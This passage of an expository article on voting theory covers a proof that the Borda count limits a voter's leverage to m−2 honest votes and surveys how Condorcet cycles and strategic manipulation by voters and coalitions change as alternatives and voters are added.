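Neither trade can change the winner from *a* to *b* without violating the exchange rate. If the first trade changed the winner this way, the new voters would be worse off than with the single ballot, and if the second did, the original voters would gain from replacing *K*+1 honest ballots with one other ballot.

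Suppose we start near a junction, on the side where *a* wins, and try to reach the side where *b* wins using only these trades and movement along the surface. The route can be arranged so that only *a* or *b* can win anywhere on it. At least one trade would then have to switch the winner from *a* to *b*, which is impossible. The trades and the surface together therefore can't produce the direction from *a*'s side to *b*'s side. By a standard fact about convex sets, a flat boundary separates that direction from everything they can produce. The vector perpendicular to this boundary is the comparison vector for *a* and *b*.

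The vector has an entry for each ranking, with three properties:

- Entries are zero or positive for rankings that put *a* above *b*, and zero or negative for the others.
- No entry is more than *K*+1 times as large as the entry of any ranking that puts *a* above *b*.
- No entry is more than *K*+1 times as far below zero as the entry of any ranking that puts *b* above *a*.

The last two extend the exchange rate to the vectors. No ballot can favour *a* over *b* more than *K*+1 times as strongly as an honest ballot from a voter who prefers *a* to *b*.

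The surface could have corners, where no direction is clearly perpendicular to it. But it can't change too steeply, so by Rademacher's theorem it is smooth almost everywhere. The proof chooses one smooth point and constructs the vectors for all pairs there, so they all lie in the same space of *m*−1 dimensions.

### The final inequality with four alternatives

The pairs *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *a* form a cycle. Their comparison vectors have 24 entries each, but all four lie in the same three-dimensional space. They are therefore linearly dependent, which means that some multiples of them, not all zero, add up to zero.

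All four multiples must be nonzero and have the same sign. Suppose the multiple for *d* over *a* were zero and the others positive. The ranking *abcd* agrees with the other three comparisons, so its entries in those vectors are zero or positive. Since the multiples add up to zero, all three entries must be zero. No other entry can then exceed *K*+1 times zero, so the vectors have no positive entries. They can't have negative entries either, because nothing would cancel them. The vectors would therefore be zero, which is a contradiction because they aren't. A multiple with the opposite sign reverses its comparison, so some ranking again agrees with all the remaining comparisons, and the same contradiction follows. Only the complete circle avoids it, because no ranking puts *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *a*.

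We can therefore rescale the vectors to *v*(*ab*), *v*(*bc*), *v*(*cd*) and *v*(*da*), so that they add up to zero on every ballot. Define a vector's spread as its largest entry minus its smallest. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Let *R* be the smallest of the four spreads, and suppose it belongs to *v*(*da*). If it belongs to another vector, start the circle somewhere else.
2. The ballot *abcd* agrees with the other three comparisons, and its reverse, *dcba*, disagrees with all of them. By the exchange rate, the spread of *v*(*ab*) is at most *K*+1 times the difference between its entries for *abcd* and *dcba*. The same is true of *v*(*bc*) and *v*(*cd*).
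3. Add these three inequalities. The three spreads are each at least *R*, so the left side is at least 3*R*.
4. Since all four vectors add up to zero on each ballot, the three differences add up to the entry of *v*(*da*) for *dcba* minus its entry for *abcd*. That is at most *R*.
5. So 3*R* is at most (*K*+1) × *R*. Dividing by *R*, which is positive, gives *K*+1 ≥ 3, so *K* is at least 2.

The Borda count turns every one of these inequalities into an equality:

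| | *a* minus *b* | *b* minus *c* | *c* minus *d* | *d* minus *a* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from *abcd* | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Points from *dcba* | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Largest entry on any ballot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Smallest entry on any ballot | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | |

Every spread is 6, and each of the first three differences is 2, so an exchange rate of 3 is exactly enough.

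With *m* alternatives, the cycle has *m* comparisons, and one ranking agrees with all but one of them. The same argument then gives *K*+1 ≥ *m*−1. The bound grows with the number of alternatives because a longer ranking must fit more steps between its top and bottom. For scoring rules, this is the earlier observation that the *m*−1 gaps on a ballot add up to a fixed total, so at least one must be small. The theorem extends this to rules that don't use points.

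A ranking can agree with any *m*−1 of the comparisons in a circle but never with all *m*. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* also relies on this fact. It builds a geometric space out of the possible rankings, which has a hole because no ranking agrees with the full circle. It shows that under a rule nobody can manipulate, one voter's hole must match a hole in the space of outcomes, and that voter is the dictator. The argument covers only rules that can't be manipulated at all, so it has no counterpart to the exchange rate.

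The circle in the final step consists of comparisons between alternatives, and no step of the argument involves counting majorities. The proof also doesn't construct an electorate where a misreport is worth *m*−2 honest votes, as the ten-voter Borda example did. That example had no Condorcet cycle.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires one limit *K* that holds for every number of voters. If a rule's leverage grows without limit as voters are added, it eventually exceeds *m*−2, but it may be lower than that in smaller electorates. With 100 alternatives, plurality has a lower leverage than the Borda count's 98 for up to 195 voters. A rule whose leverage was at most √*n* would stay below 98 for up to 9,603 voters.

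Nobody knows whether such a rule exists. Berker and colleagues consider it worth looking for, since alternatives sometimes far outnumber voters, as when a few search engines rank many web pages. Such a rule could also prevent manipulation in the game where every voter chooses between a false ballot and *k* extra honest copies. If *k* equals *n*, the original number of voters, each voter faces at most *n*² ballots, counting her own. Her leverage is then at most *n*, so honesty is always a best choice.

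The theorem also assumes that the ballots and the tie-breaking order fully determine the winner. If a rule instead draws one ballot at random and elects its top choice, it treats all voters alike, every alternative can win, and nobody gains by lying. Gibbard studied rules with lotteries in a 1978 paper, and Berker and colleagues ask whether his result has a numerical version like theirs.

The lower bound also holds for groups, because a group may have just one member. The upper bound can fail for groups, as it does for Copeland's method, but the Borda count keeps its limit of *m*−2 for groups of any size. If a group elects *x* by misreporting, the earlier argument for a single voter applies to each member, so with *m*−2 honest copies of every member's ballot, no alternative that all the members like less than *x* can beat *x*.

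Other rules besides the Borda count attain the bound. Breaking Borda's ties in a different order gives a different rule with the same leverage. Berker and colleagues note that other slight modifications also attain the bound, even if the rule must elect any alternative that everyone ranks first and give the same result when every ballot is copied the same number of times. They leave open which further conditions would single out the Borda count.

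## How do cycles and manipulation change as alternatives are added?

The limit of *m*−2 honest votes under the Borda count describes only the worst profile. Estimating how common cycles and successful misreports are requires a model of how voters form their rankings. Most studies use impartial culture, under which voters choose independently and all rankings are equally likely. One ballot matters less as voters are added with the number of alternatives fixed, but it usually matters more as alternatives are added with the number of voters fixed. Under impartial culture, cycles become more common in both cases.

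### How often random voters produce a cycle

Three voters can rank three alternatives in 216 ways, and 12 of those profiles (5.6%) contain a Condorcet cycle. The share rises as voters join but levels off at 8.8%. It rises much further as alternatives join. In very large electorates, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is:

| Alternatives | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
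| 5 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% |
| 20 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 91.2% |

A Condorcet winner is as rare with a hundred alternatives as a cycle is with three. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives the formula for these probabilities in the limit of many voters. In its simulations with three alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner zigzags between odd and even numbers of voters, because ties are possible when the number is even. For odd numbers, the limit is very accurate even in small electorates.

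With ten alternatives, a Condorcet winner exists in 51% of elections. If an alternative's nine pairwise comparisons were independent, it would win all of them with probability 1/512, and only 2% of elections would have a Condorcet winner. The comparisons are correlated because they use the same ballots. A voter who ranks *a* above *b* probably ranks *a* high, so there is a two-thirds chance that she also ranks it above *c*.

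Duncan Black suggested that Condorcet winners become rarer as alternatives are added, and Kelly later stated two conjectures about how their frequency depends on the numbers of voters and alternatives. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that, for very large electorates, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with every added alternative and tends to zero. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026) shows that, for every odd number of voters, this probability strictly falls whenever one alternative or two voters are added.

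### When the voters are few

A small committee choosing from a long list is the opposite case. Robert May worked out how the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as alternatives are added for three voters, and Lisa Sauermann did so for every larger odd number. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) summarises their results. With 2*k*−1 voters and *m* alternatives, the chance shrinks in proportion to *m* to the power −(*k*−1)/*k*. For three voters this is 1/√*m*, so four times as many alternatives halve the chance. For five voters, eight times as many cut it to a quarter.

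With three voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls slowly as the number of alternatives, *m*, grows. Its leading term is about 2.8/√*m*, which is a reliable estimate only for very large *m*. Even with 10,000 alternatives, there is a Condorcet winner nearly 3% of the time.

Earlier researchers proved that impartial culture is the worst case for cycles with three alternatives, under an extra condition on the voters' preferences. It is often treated as the worst case in general, but this is false without that condition. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) identifies the lowest possible probability that a Condorcet winner exists, for any number of alternatives and any odd number of voters. One distribution that attains this minimum has each voter independently draw one of the *m* cyclic permutations of a single ranking.

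Only the voters who rank *b* first prefer it to its predecessor in the cycle, so *b* can be the Condorcet winner only if more than half of all voters rank it first. With ten alternatives and five voters, a Condorcet winner exists 8.6% of the time. With three alternatives and 101 voters, one exists less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 91% under impartial culture.

### How rare cycles are in real elections

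Condorcet cycles are much rarer in real electorates than in random ones. Of 189 American ranked-ballot elections between 2004 and 2022 in one database, only one had a cycle, the 2021 contest for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis City Council. Another American cycle, outside that count, occurred in the 2022 election for a school board seat in Oakland, where Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 votes to 11,322, Hutchinson beat Resnick, and Resnick beat Manigo.

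Larger collections give similar figures. Among 883 three-candidate contests extracted from ballots collected by the Electoral Reform Society in Britain, 0.7% had a cycle. In surveys where Americans rated politicians, the figure was 0.4%. A summary of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but researchers are more likely to report elections with cycles, which probably inflates the figure.

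Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs the online polling site Condorcet Internet Voting Service, examined 10,354 of its nonpolitical polls. He found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

More voters mean slightly more cycles under impartial culture and far fewer in these polls. Random voters have no collective preference between *a* and *b*, so chance decides the majority however many people vote. If 55% of a real population prefers *a*, a larger electorate is more likely to produce a majority for *a*. Cycles then persist only where the population's own majorities form a cycle or where several contests are nearly even, as in Oakland.

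By the same reasoning, adding alternatives should have a limited effect. A new candidate creates new comparisons, but most won't be nearly even if voters broadly agree about who is strong. In simulations that place voters and candidates in a space of political positions, elections with five candidates and 201 voters produced a cycle at most 2% of the time, whereas the table above gives 25% for five alternatives.

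### Many voters and a small coalition

A few voters can change the winner under a scoring rule only if the scores are close. Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, proved that under any scoring rule, the chance that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate the result falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters.

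The proof uses the score difference between two alternatives. Each ballot contributes to this difference, and the contributions average zero because all rankings are equally likely. Their sum over *n* voters therefore has a typical size of √*n*. A coalition of fixed size can shift the difference only by a fixed amount, so the chance that the difference is small enough for the coalition to overturn shrinks like 1/√*n*. Voters don't have to be independent for the proof to work, and neighbours may have similar preferences as long as the correlation fades quickly enough with distance.

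For the Borda count they also calculated figures for small electorates:

| Other voters | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.5% | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% |

These are in effect the chances that one particular alternative ties with another or trails it by no more than the largest swing a single voter can cause. They count close scores whether or not the two alternatives are in the lead. Adding alternatives makes it easier for one ballot to reverse a given pair, but only up to a point. Extending the calculation to larger electorates gives a chance of about 0.56/√*n* for three alternatives and at most 0.98/√*n* for any number.

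Cycles matter more under some rules that aren't scoring rules. Baharad and Neeman describe one for three alternatives and an odd number of voters. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it elects *a* if an even number of voters rank *a* first, and *b* if the number is odd. One voter can manipulate this rule at every profile without a Condorcet winner, so at least 8.8% of profiles remain manipulable by a single voter however large the electorate. This doesn't happen under any scoring rule, because a cycle among thousands of voters usually leaves a score difference too large for one ballot to overcome.

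### How cycles and close scores are connected

Cycles and close scores still tend to occur together. With three alternatives, Zwicker's formula gives each majority margin as one third of the sum of the spin and twice the difference between the two Borda scores. A cycle can therefore occur only if the Borda winner leads the runner-up by less than half the size of the spin.

In a large impartial-culture electorate, the spin is independent of the Borda scores, so we can estimate how much closer elections with a cycle are. The average lead is about 0.31√*n* points in elections with a cycle and 0.85√*n* points in all elections, or 31 and 85 points with 10,000 voters. Each well-placed voter can close one point by misreporting, so these are also the average numbers of manipulators needed to close the lead.

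When one voter can manipulate an election, the two leading alternatives are nearly tied. By one estimate, about a quarter of these elections have a cycle, nearly three times the 8.8% share among all elections. The other three quarters have a Condorcet winner, but one voter can still change the outcome by misreporting their preferences.

### How large the coalition must be

The threshold near √*n*, which Procaccia and Rosenschein found for a fixed number of alternatives, says little about what happens when that number grows.

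The explicit guarantee from Mossel and colleagues shows why. Under impartial culture and a neutral rule, a coalition picked in advance from *n* voters can elect any alternative with 90% probability if it has at least *c*√*n* members. By their formula, *c* is about 390 with three alternatives, 13,700 with five and a billion with ten. The coalition would be smaller than the electorate only if there were more than 149,000 voters with three alternatives, or 187 million with five. The proof needs so many people because it ensures that the coalition contains enough voters with each of the *m*! possible rankings, whereas real manipulators need voters with only a few of them.

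Pritchard and Slinko calculated a more realistic figure, the average number of best-placed voters needed to close the gap between the top two alternatives. For *m* alternatives it is a constant times √*n*, and for 10,000 voters it comes to:

| Alternatives | Borda count | Plurality | Approval of half the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 37 | 42 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 37 |
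| 6 | 29 | 26 | 34 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| 100 (estimate) | 11 | 4 | 18 |

The last column uses *k*-approval with *k* equal to half of *m*, rounded down. The last row extends the formula beyond their table and assumes an electorate large enough for normal approximations to hold.

Three changes shrink the Borda coalition from 85 voters to 20 between three and ten alternatives:

- The leaders get closer because there are more contenders. The gap between the best two of *m* random scores, measured in standard deviations, falls from 1.04 with three alternatives to 0.57 with ten. It keeps falling after that, but slowly, to about 0.36 with a hundred.
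- The scores themselves spread out less. On a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first, the standard deviation of the points on a Borda ballot drops from 0.41 to 0.32, and it never goes below 0.29.
- Each voter's largest swing grows from 1/2 to 8/9 on the same scale. It can't pass 1, so most of this effect is over by ten alternatives.

Together, the first two reduce the average lead by a little more than half, and the third makes each manipulator almost twice as effective.

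Under plurality the swing is always 1, so only the gap between the top two alternatives matters. This gap shrinks as alternatives are added because more of them divide the same first places. With a hundred alternatives, the leader is typically about four votes ahead. Approving half the alternatives gives the most varied scores of any scoring rule and therefore the largest gaps. The Borda count still resists manipulation better with three or four alternatives because its swings are smaller, but it loses this advantage by five.

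Nobody holds elections in which voters must approve exactly half the candidates. Pritchard and Slinko cite an experiment at the 2002 French presidential election, which had 16 candidates, where voters could approve as many as they liked and approved three on average. If 3-approval fairly represents such voting, manipulating the Borda count takes a larger coalition than manipulating 3-approval only when there are at least 28 candidates.

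The formula's averages are idealised, and they exceed those in an older simulation by Chamberlin with 1,000 voters and three alternatives. Chamberlin found that the smallest coalitions able to manipulate the result averaged 12.4 voters under plurality and 15.4 under the Borda count, while the formula predicts 15.4 and 26.8. Pritchard and Slinko suggest that the difference arises because Chamberlin counted only the elections, about 30% of the total, in which all four rules he tested could be manipulated.

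### Why the ranking of rules changes at five or six alternatives

An average can hide how often a very small or a very large coalition succeeds. Pritchard and Wilson therefore worked out the whole distribution of the smallest coalition's size under impartial culture. The problem starts as a large optimisation over all *m*! kinds of voter. In large electorates it reduces to two conditions on a coalition that supports the runner-up *b* against the winner *a*:

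1. The members' combined swing must be at least *a*'s lead over *b*.
2. The points the members can add to *b* must be enough to bring it up to the average score.

The second condition is enough to keep a third alternative from winning because a large random electorate contains voters of every kind, so the coalition can arrange the remaining points to stop any other alternative from overtaking *b*. Neither condition involves a majority comparison. Under impartial culture, the size of the smallest coalition depends only on the winner's score, the runner-up's score and the average.

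For the Borda count and *k*-approval with *k* below *m*−1, the second condition never matters, and the smallest coalition is the lead divided by one voter's largest swing. Under veto it matters a great deal, because *b*'s supporters can't raise its score, so no coalition can elect a runner-up that is below the average. The chance that the runner-up is below the average is 50% with three alternatives, about 17.5% with four and 4.9% with five. Pritchard and Wilson found veto's advantage almost imperceptible by six alternatives.

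They call one rule better than another only if it is no more vulnerable to coalitions of any size. By this test:

- Plurality is always worse than both the Borda count and veto.
- No rule is better than veto, because every other scoring rule can almost always be manipulated by a large enough coalition.
- No rule is better than the Borda count with three or four alternatives, but approving half of them is better from five upwards.

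With three alternatives, the rules differ widely in how manipulable they are. With five, all are about equally manipulable, whatever the coalition's size. With six or more, the rule of approving half the alternatives is clearly the most resistant to manipulation. Plurality and veto become almost indistinguishable.

Pritchard and Wilson chose impartial culture because it makes races close and Condorcet winners rarer, which makes manipulation easy to study. They warn that the assumption is least convincing with many candidates, since it implies that all are about equally popular. A real field of twenty candidates usually has a few serious contenders, so the average gap between the leaders probably shrinks much less than it does in the table.

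### When all vote counts are equally likely

The results for large electorates change under impartial anonymous culture, a model in which all possible totals of voters for each ranking are equally likely. Lopsided totals such as 900 *abc* and 100 *cba* are therefore as probable as any others. Voters tend to agree more, and score gaps are typically proportional to *n* instead of √*n*.

In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, Slinko proved that under this model a coalition of *k* voters can influence at most a fraction *Dₘk*/*n* of all vote counts, where *Dₘ* depends on the rule and the number of alternatives. The proof treats a near-tie between two alternatives as an equation that the vote counts must satisfy, and shows that any such equation holds for at most a fraction *c*/*n* of all possible counts, where *c* is a constant. Under impartial culture, the corresponding bound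 on a coalition's influence is a constant times *k*/√*n*.

The constant in the proof is too large for the bound to show how vulnerability changes with *m*. For the Borda count, it is 9,720 with three alternatives and about 5 × 10²⁵ with four. The true constant for one voter and three alternatives is only 25/12, according to a calculation by Favardin and colleagues that Slinko cites.

Comparing impartial culture with impartial anonymous culture helps separate the effect of cycles from that of close scores. With 1,000 voters and three alternatives, a single voter can manipulate the Borda count in 2.7% of cases under impartial culture, by a rough estimate, and in about 0.2% under impartial anonymous culture. The frequency of cycles in large electorates falls much less, from 8.8% to 6.25%. If cycles were the main cause of manipulability, the two frequencies should fall by similar proportions.

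When coalitions can be any size, they can manipulate 7/24 of vote counts under plurality in the same model, and about half under the Borda count. Both shares are several times larger than the share of vote counts that produce a cycle.

### Few voters and many alternatives

Dey and Narahari fix the number of voters and let the number of alternatives grow, as when a committee chooses among many job applicants. Most of the literature lets the number of voters grow. In their setup, the potential manipulators are newcomers who vote after everyone else. A profile counts as safe only if no newcomer, whatever her true ranking, could gain by misreporting it. A rule passes their test if almost every profile is safe once there are enough alternatives.

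Under impartial culture, only plurality with a single newcomer and ties broken in her favour passes. Suppose five voters choose among 100 alternatives. The chance that they all have different favourites is 90%, and with 1,000 alternatives it is 99%. When their favourites all differ, five alternatives have one vote each. If the newcomer votes honestly, her favourite then wins, either outright or by the tie-break, so she has no reason to lie.

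The other cases fail for different reasons:

- If ties go against the newcomer under plurality, an honest vote for a sixth alternative is wasted. She does better by giving a second vote to the one she likes best among the five.
- Under 2-approval, her two honest votes may go to a favourite that nobody else approved and a second choice with one vote. The second choice wins with two. By approving her favourite and an alternative without support, she ties her favourite with the leaders and wins the tie.
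- Under veto, five voters can rule out at most five of the 100 alternatives. The rest tie, and with a fixed tie-breaking order the first of them wins. A newcomer who prefers the next one in that order can elect it by ranking the winner last. If her ranking is random, there is a 49% chance that she gains this way.

When two or more new voters join, plurality can also be manipulated, even if ties are broken in their favour. They can combine their votes on a shared second choice when none of them can get her own favourite elected.

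As alternatives are added, the chance that five random voters have a Condorcet winner tends to zero, so almost every profile has a cycle or ties in its majorities. The chance that a newcomer can gain by lying also tends to zero, but only under plurality with favourable ties. Even then, any of the five original voters can still elect another voter's favourite by switching her vote to it.

### The Borda count with many alternatives

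Dey and Narahari prove that, for the Borda count under impartial culture, the share of profiles a newcomer could manipulate tends to 100% as alternatives are added. With *m* alternatives, a newcomer who ranks the runner-up just above the winner gives it only one more point if she votes honestly, but she can give it *m*−1 more by lying. So whenever a sole winner leads by fewer than *m* points, newcomers with some true rankings would gain by lying.

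The proof shows that such a small lead becomes almost certain:

1. Call an alternative popular if every voter places it near the top, within the first λ*m*^((*n*−1)/*n*) places, where λ is a constant.
2. Each alternative has a small chance of being popular, but there are many alternatives. On average λⁿ of them are, and the chance that at least two are tends to 1 − (1 + λⁿ)e^(−λⁿ), which is close to 1 when λ is large.
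3. If *m* is large enough, a popular alternative falls fewer than *m* points short of the highest possible score. The winner has at least as many points as either popular alternative, so its lead over the runner-up is also below *m*.

With five voters, 100,000 alternatives and λ = 1.5, the chance that all five voters rank at least two of the same alternatives in their first 15,000 places is over 99%. With only 1,000 alternatives, the proof gives a weak guarantee, but the true share of manipulable profiles is probably high. When five voters rank 100 alternatives, the Borda winner leads the runner-up by about 23 points on average, according to a normal approximation that is rough for so few voters. One voter's misreport can change that gap by up to 98 points.

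By the same approximation, with three alternatives, one voter's largest possible swing is smaller than the average lead whenever there are two or more voters. With ten alternatives it exceeds the average lead in electorates of up to about 24 voters, and with a hundred in electorates of up to about 88. These figures are for the best-placed voter, who ranks the runner-up just above the winner. Only one random voter in *m* does so, and the rest have smaller swings or prefer the winner.

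Dey and Narahari also study a model in which all possible lists of total scores are equally likely. Their results for plurality, veto and *k*-approval follow the same pattern in this model, and they conjecture that the two models always agree. They leave the Borda count unresolved.

They conclude that elections where a manipulation is hard to compute are very likely to be manipulable. This conclusion is less certain than the theorem, which covers typical profiles and might not hold for the very unusual ones that make up the known hard cases.

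### When many voters share a ranking

Adding alternatives can make manipulation easier even when there is no cycle. In Durand's model, a share θ of a large electorate holds one common ranking and everyone else ranks at random. The random voters split evenly on every pair, so for any θ above zero the majorities follow the common ranking and its top alternative, *a*, is the Condorcet winner.

Under plurality, *a* gets the whole common group and one in *m* of the random voters, or θ + (1−θ)/*m* of the votes. Half of the random voters prefer any given rival to *a*. If they all vote for that rival, it gets (1−θ)/2 of the votes and wins if θ is below (*m*−2)/(3*m*−2).

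Under the Borda count, the most dangerous rival is *b*, the second choice of the common group, which trails *a* by only one point on each of that group's ballots. The half of the random voters who prefer *b* rank it first and *a* last. They succeed if θ is below (*m*−2)/(*m*+1). These formulas reproduce Durand's thresholds for five alternatives and extend them to other numbers:

| Alternatives | Plurality | Borda count |
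|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 73% |
| 100 | 33% | 97% |

With a hundred alternatives, a coalition can defeat *a* under the Borda count even if 95% of voters share the same ranking with *a* on top. Each of these voters gives *a* only one point more than *b*. Each of the 2.5% of voters who prefer *b* can shift the difference by 98 points if they sincerely rank the two side by side, by moving *b* to the top and *a* to the bottom. Under plurality, *a* is always safe from such a coalition if the common group is more than a third of the electorate.

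Because these coalitions contain a fixed share of the electorate, they are far larger than those under impartial culture and would be harder to organise. Real voters seldom divide into one bloc and a random remainder, so the percentages are not forecasts for any particular election.
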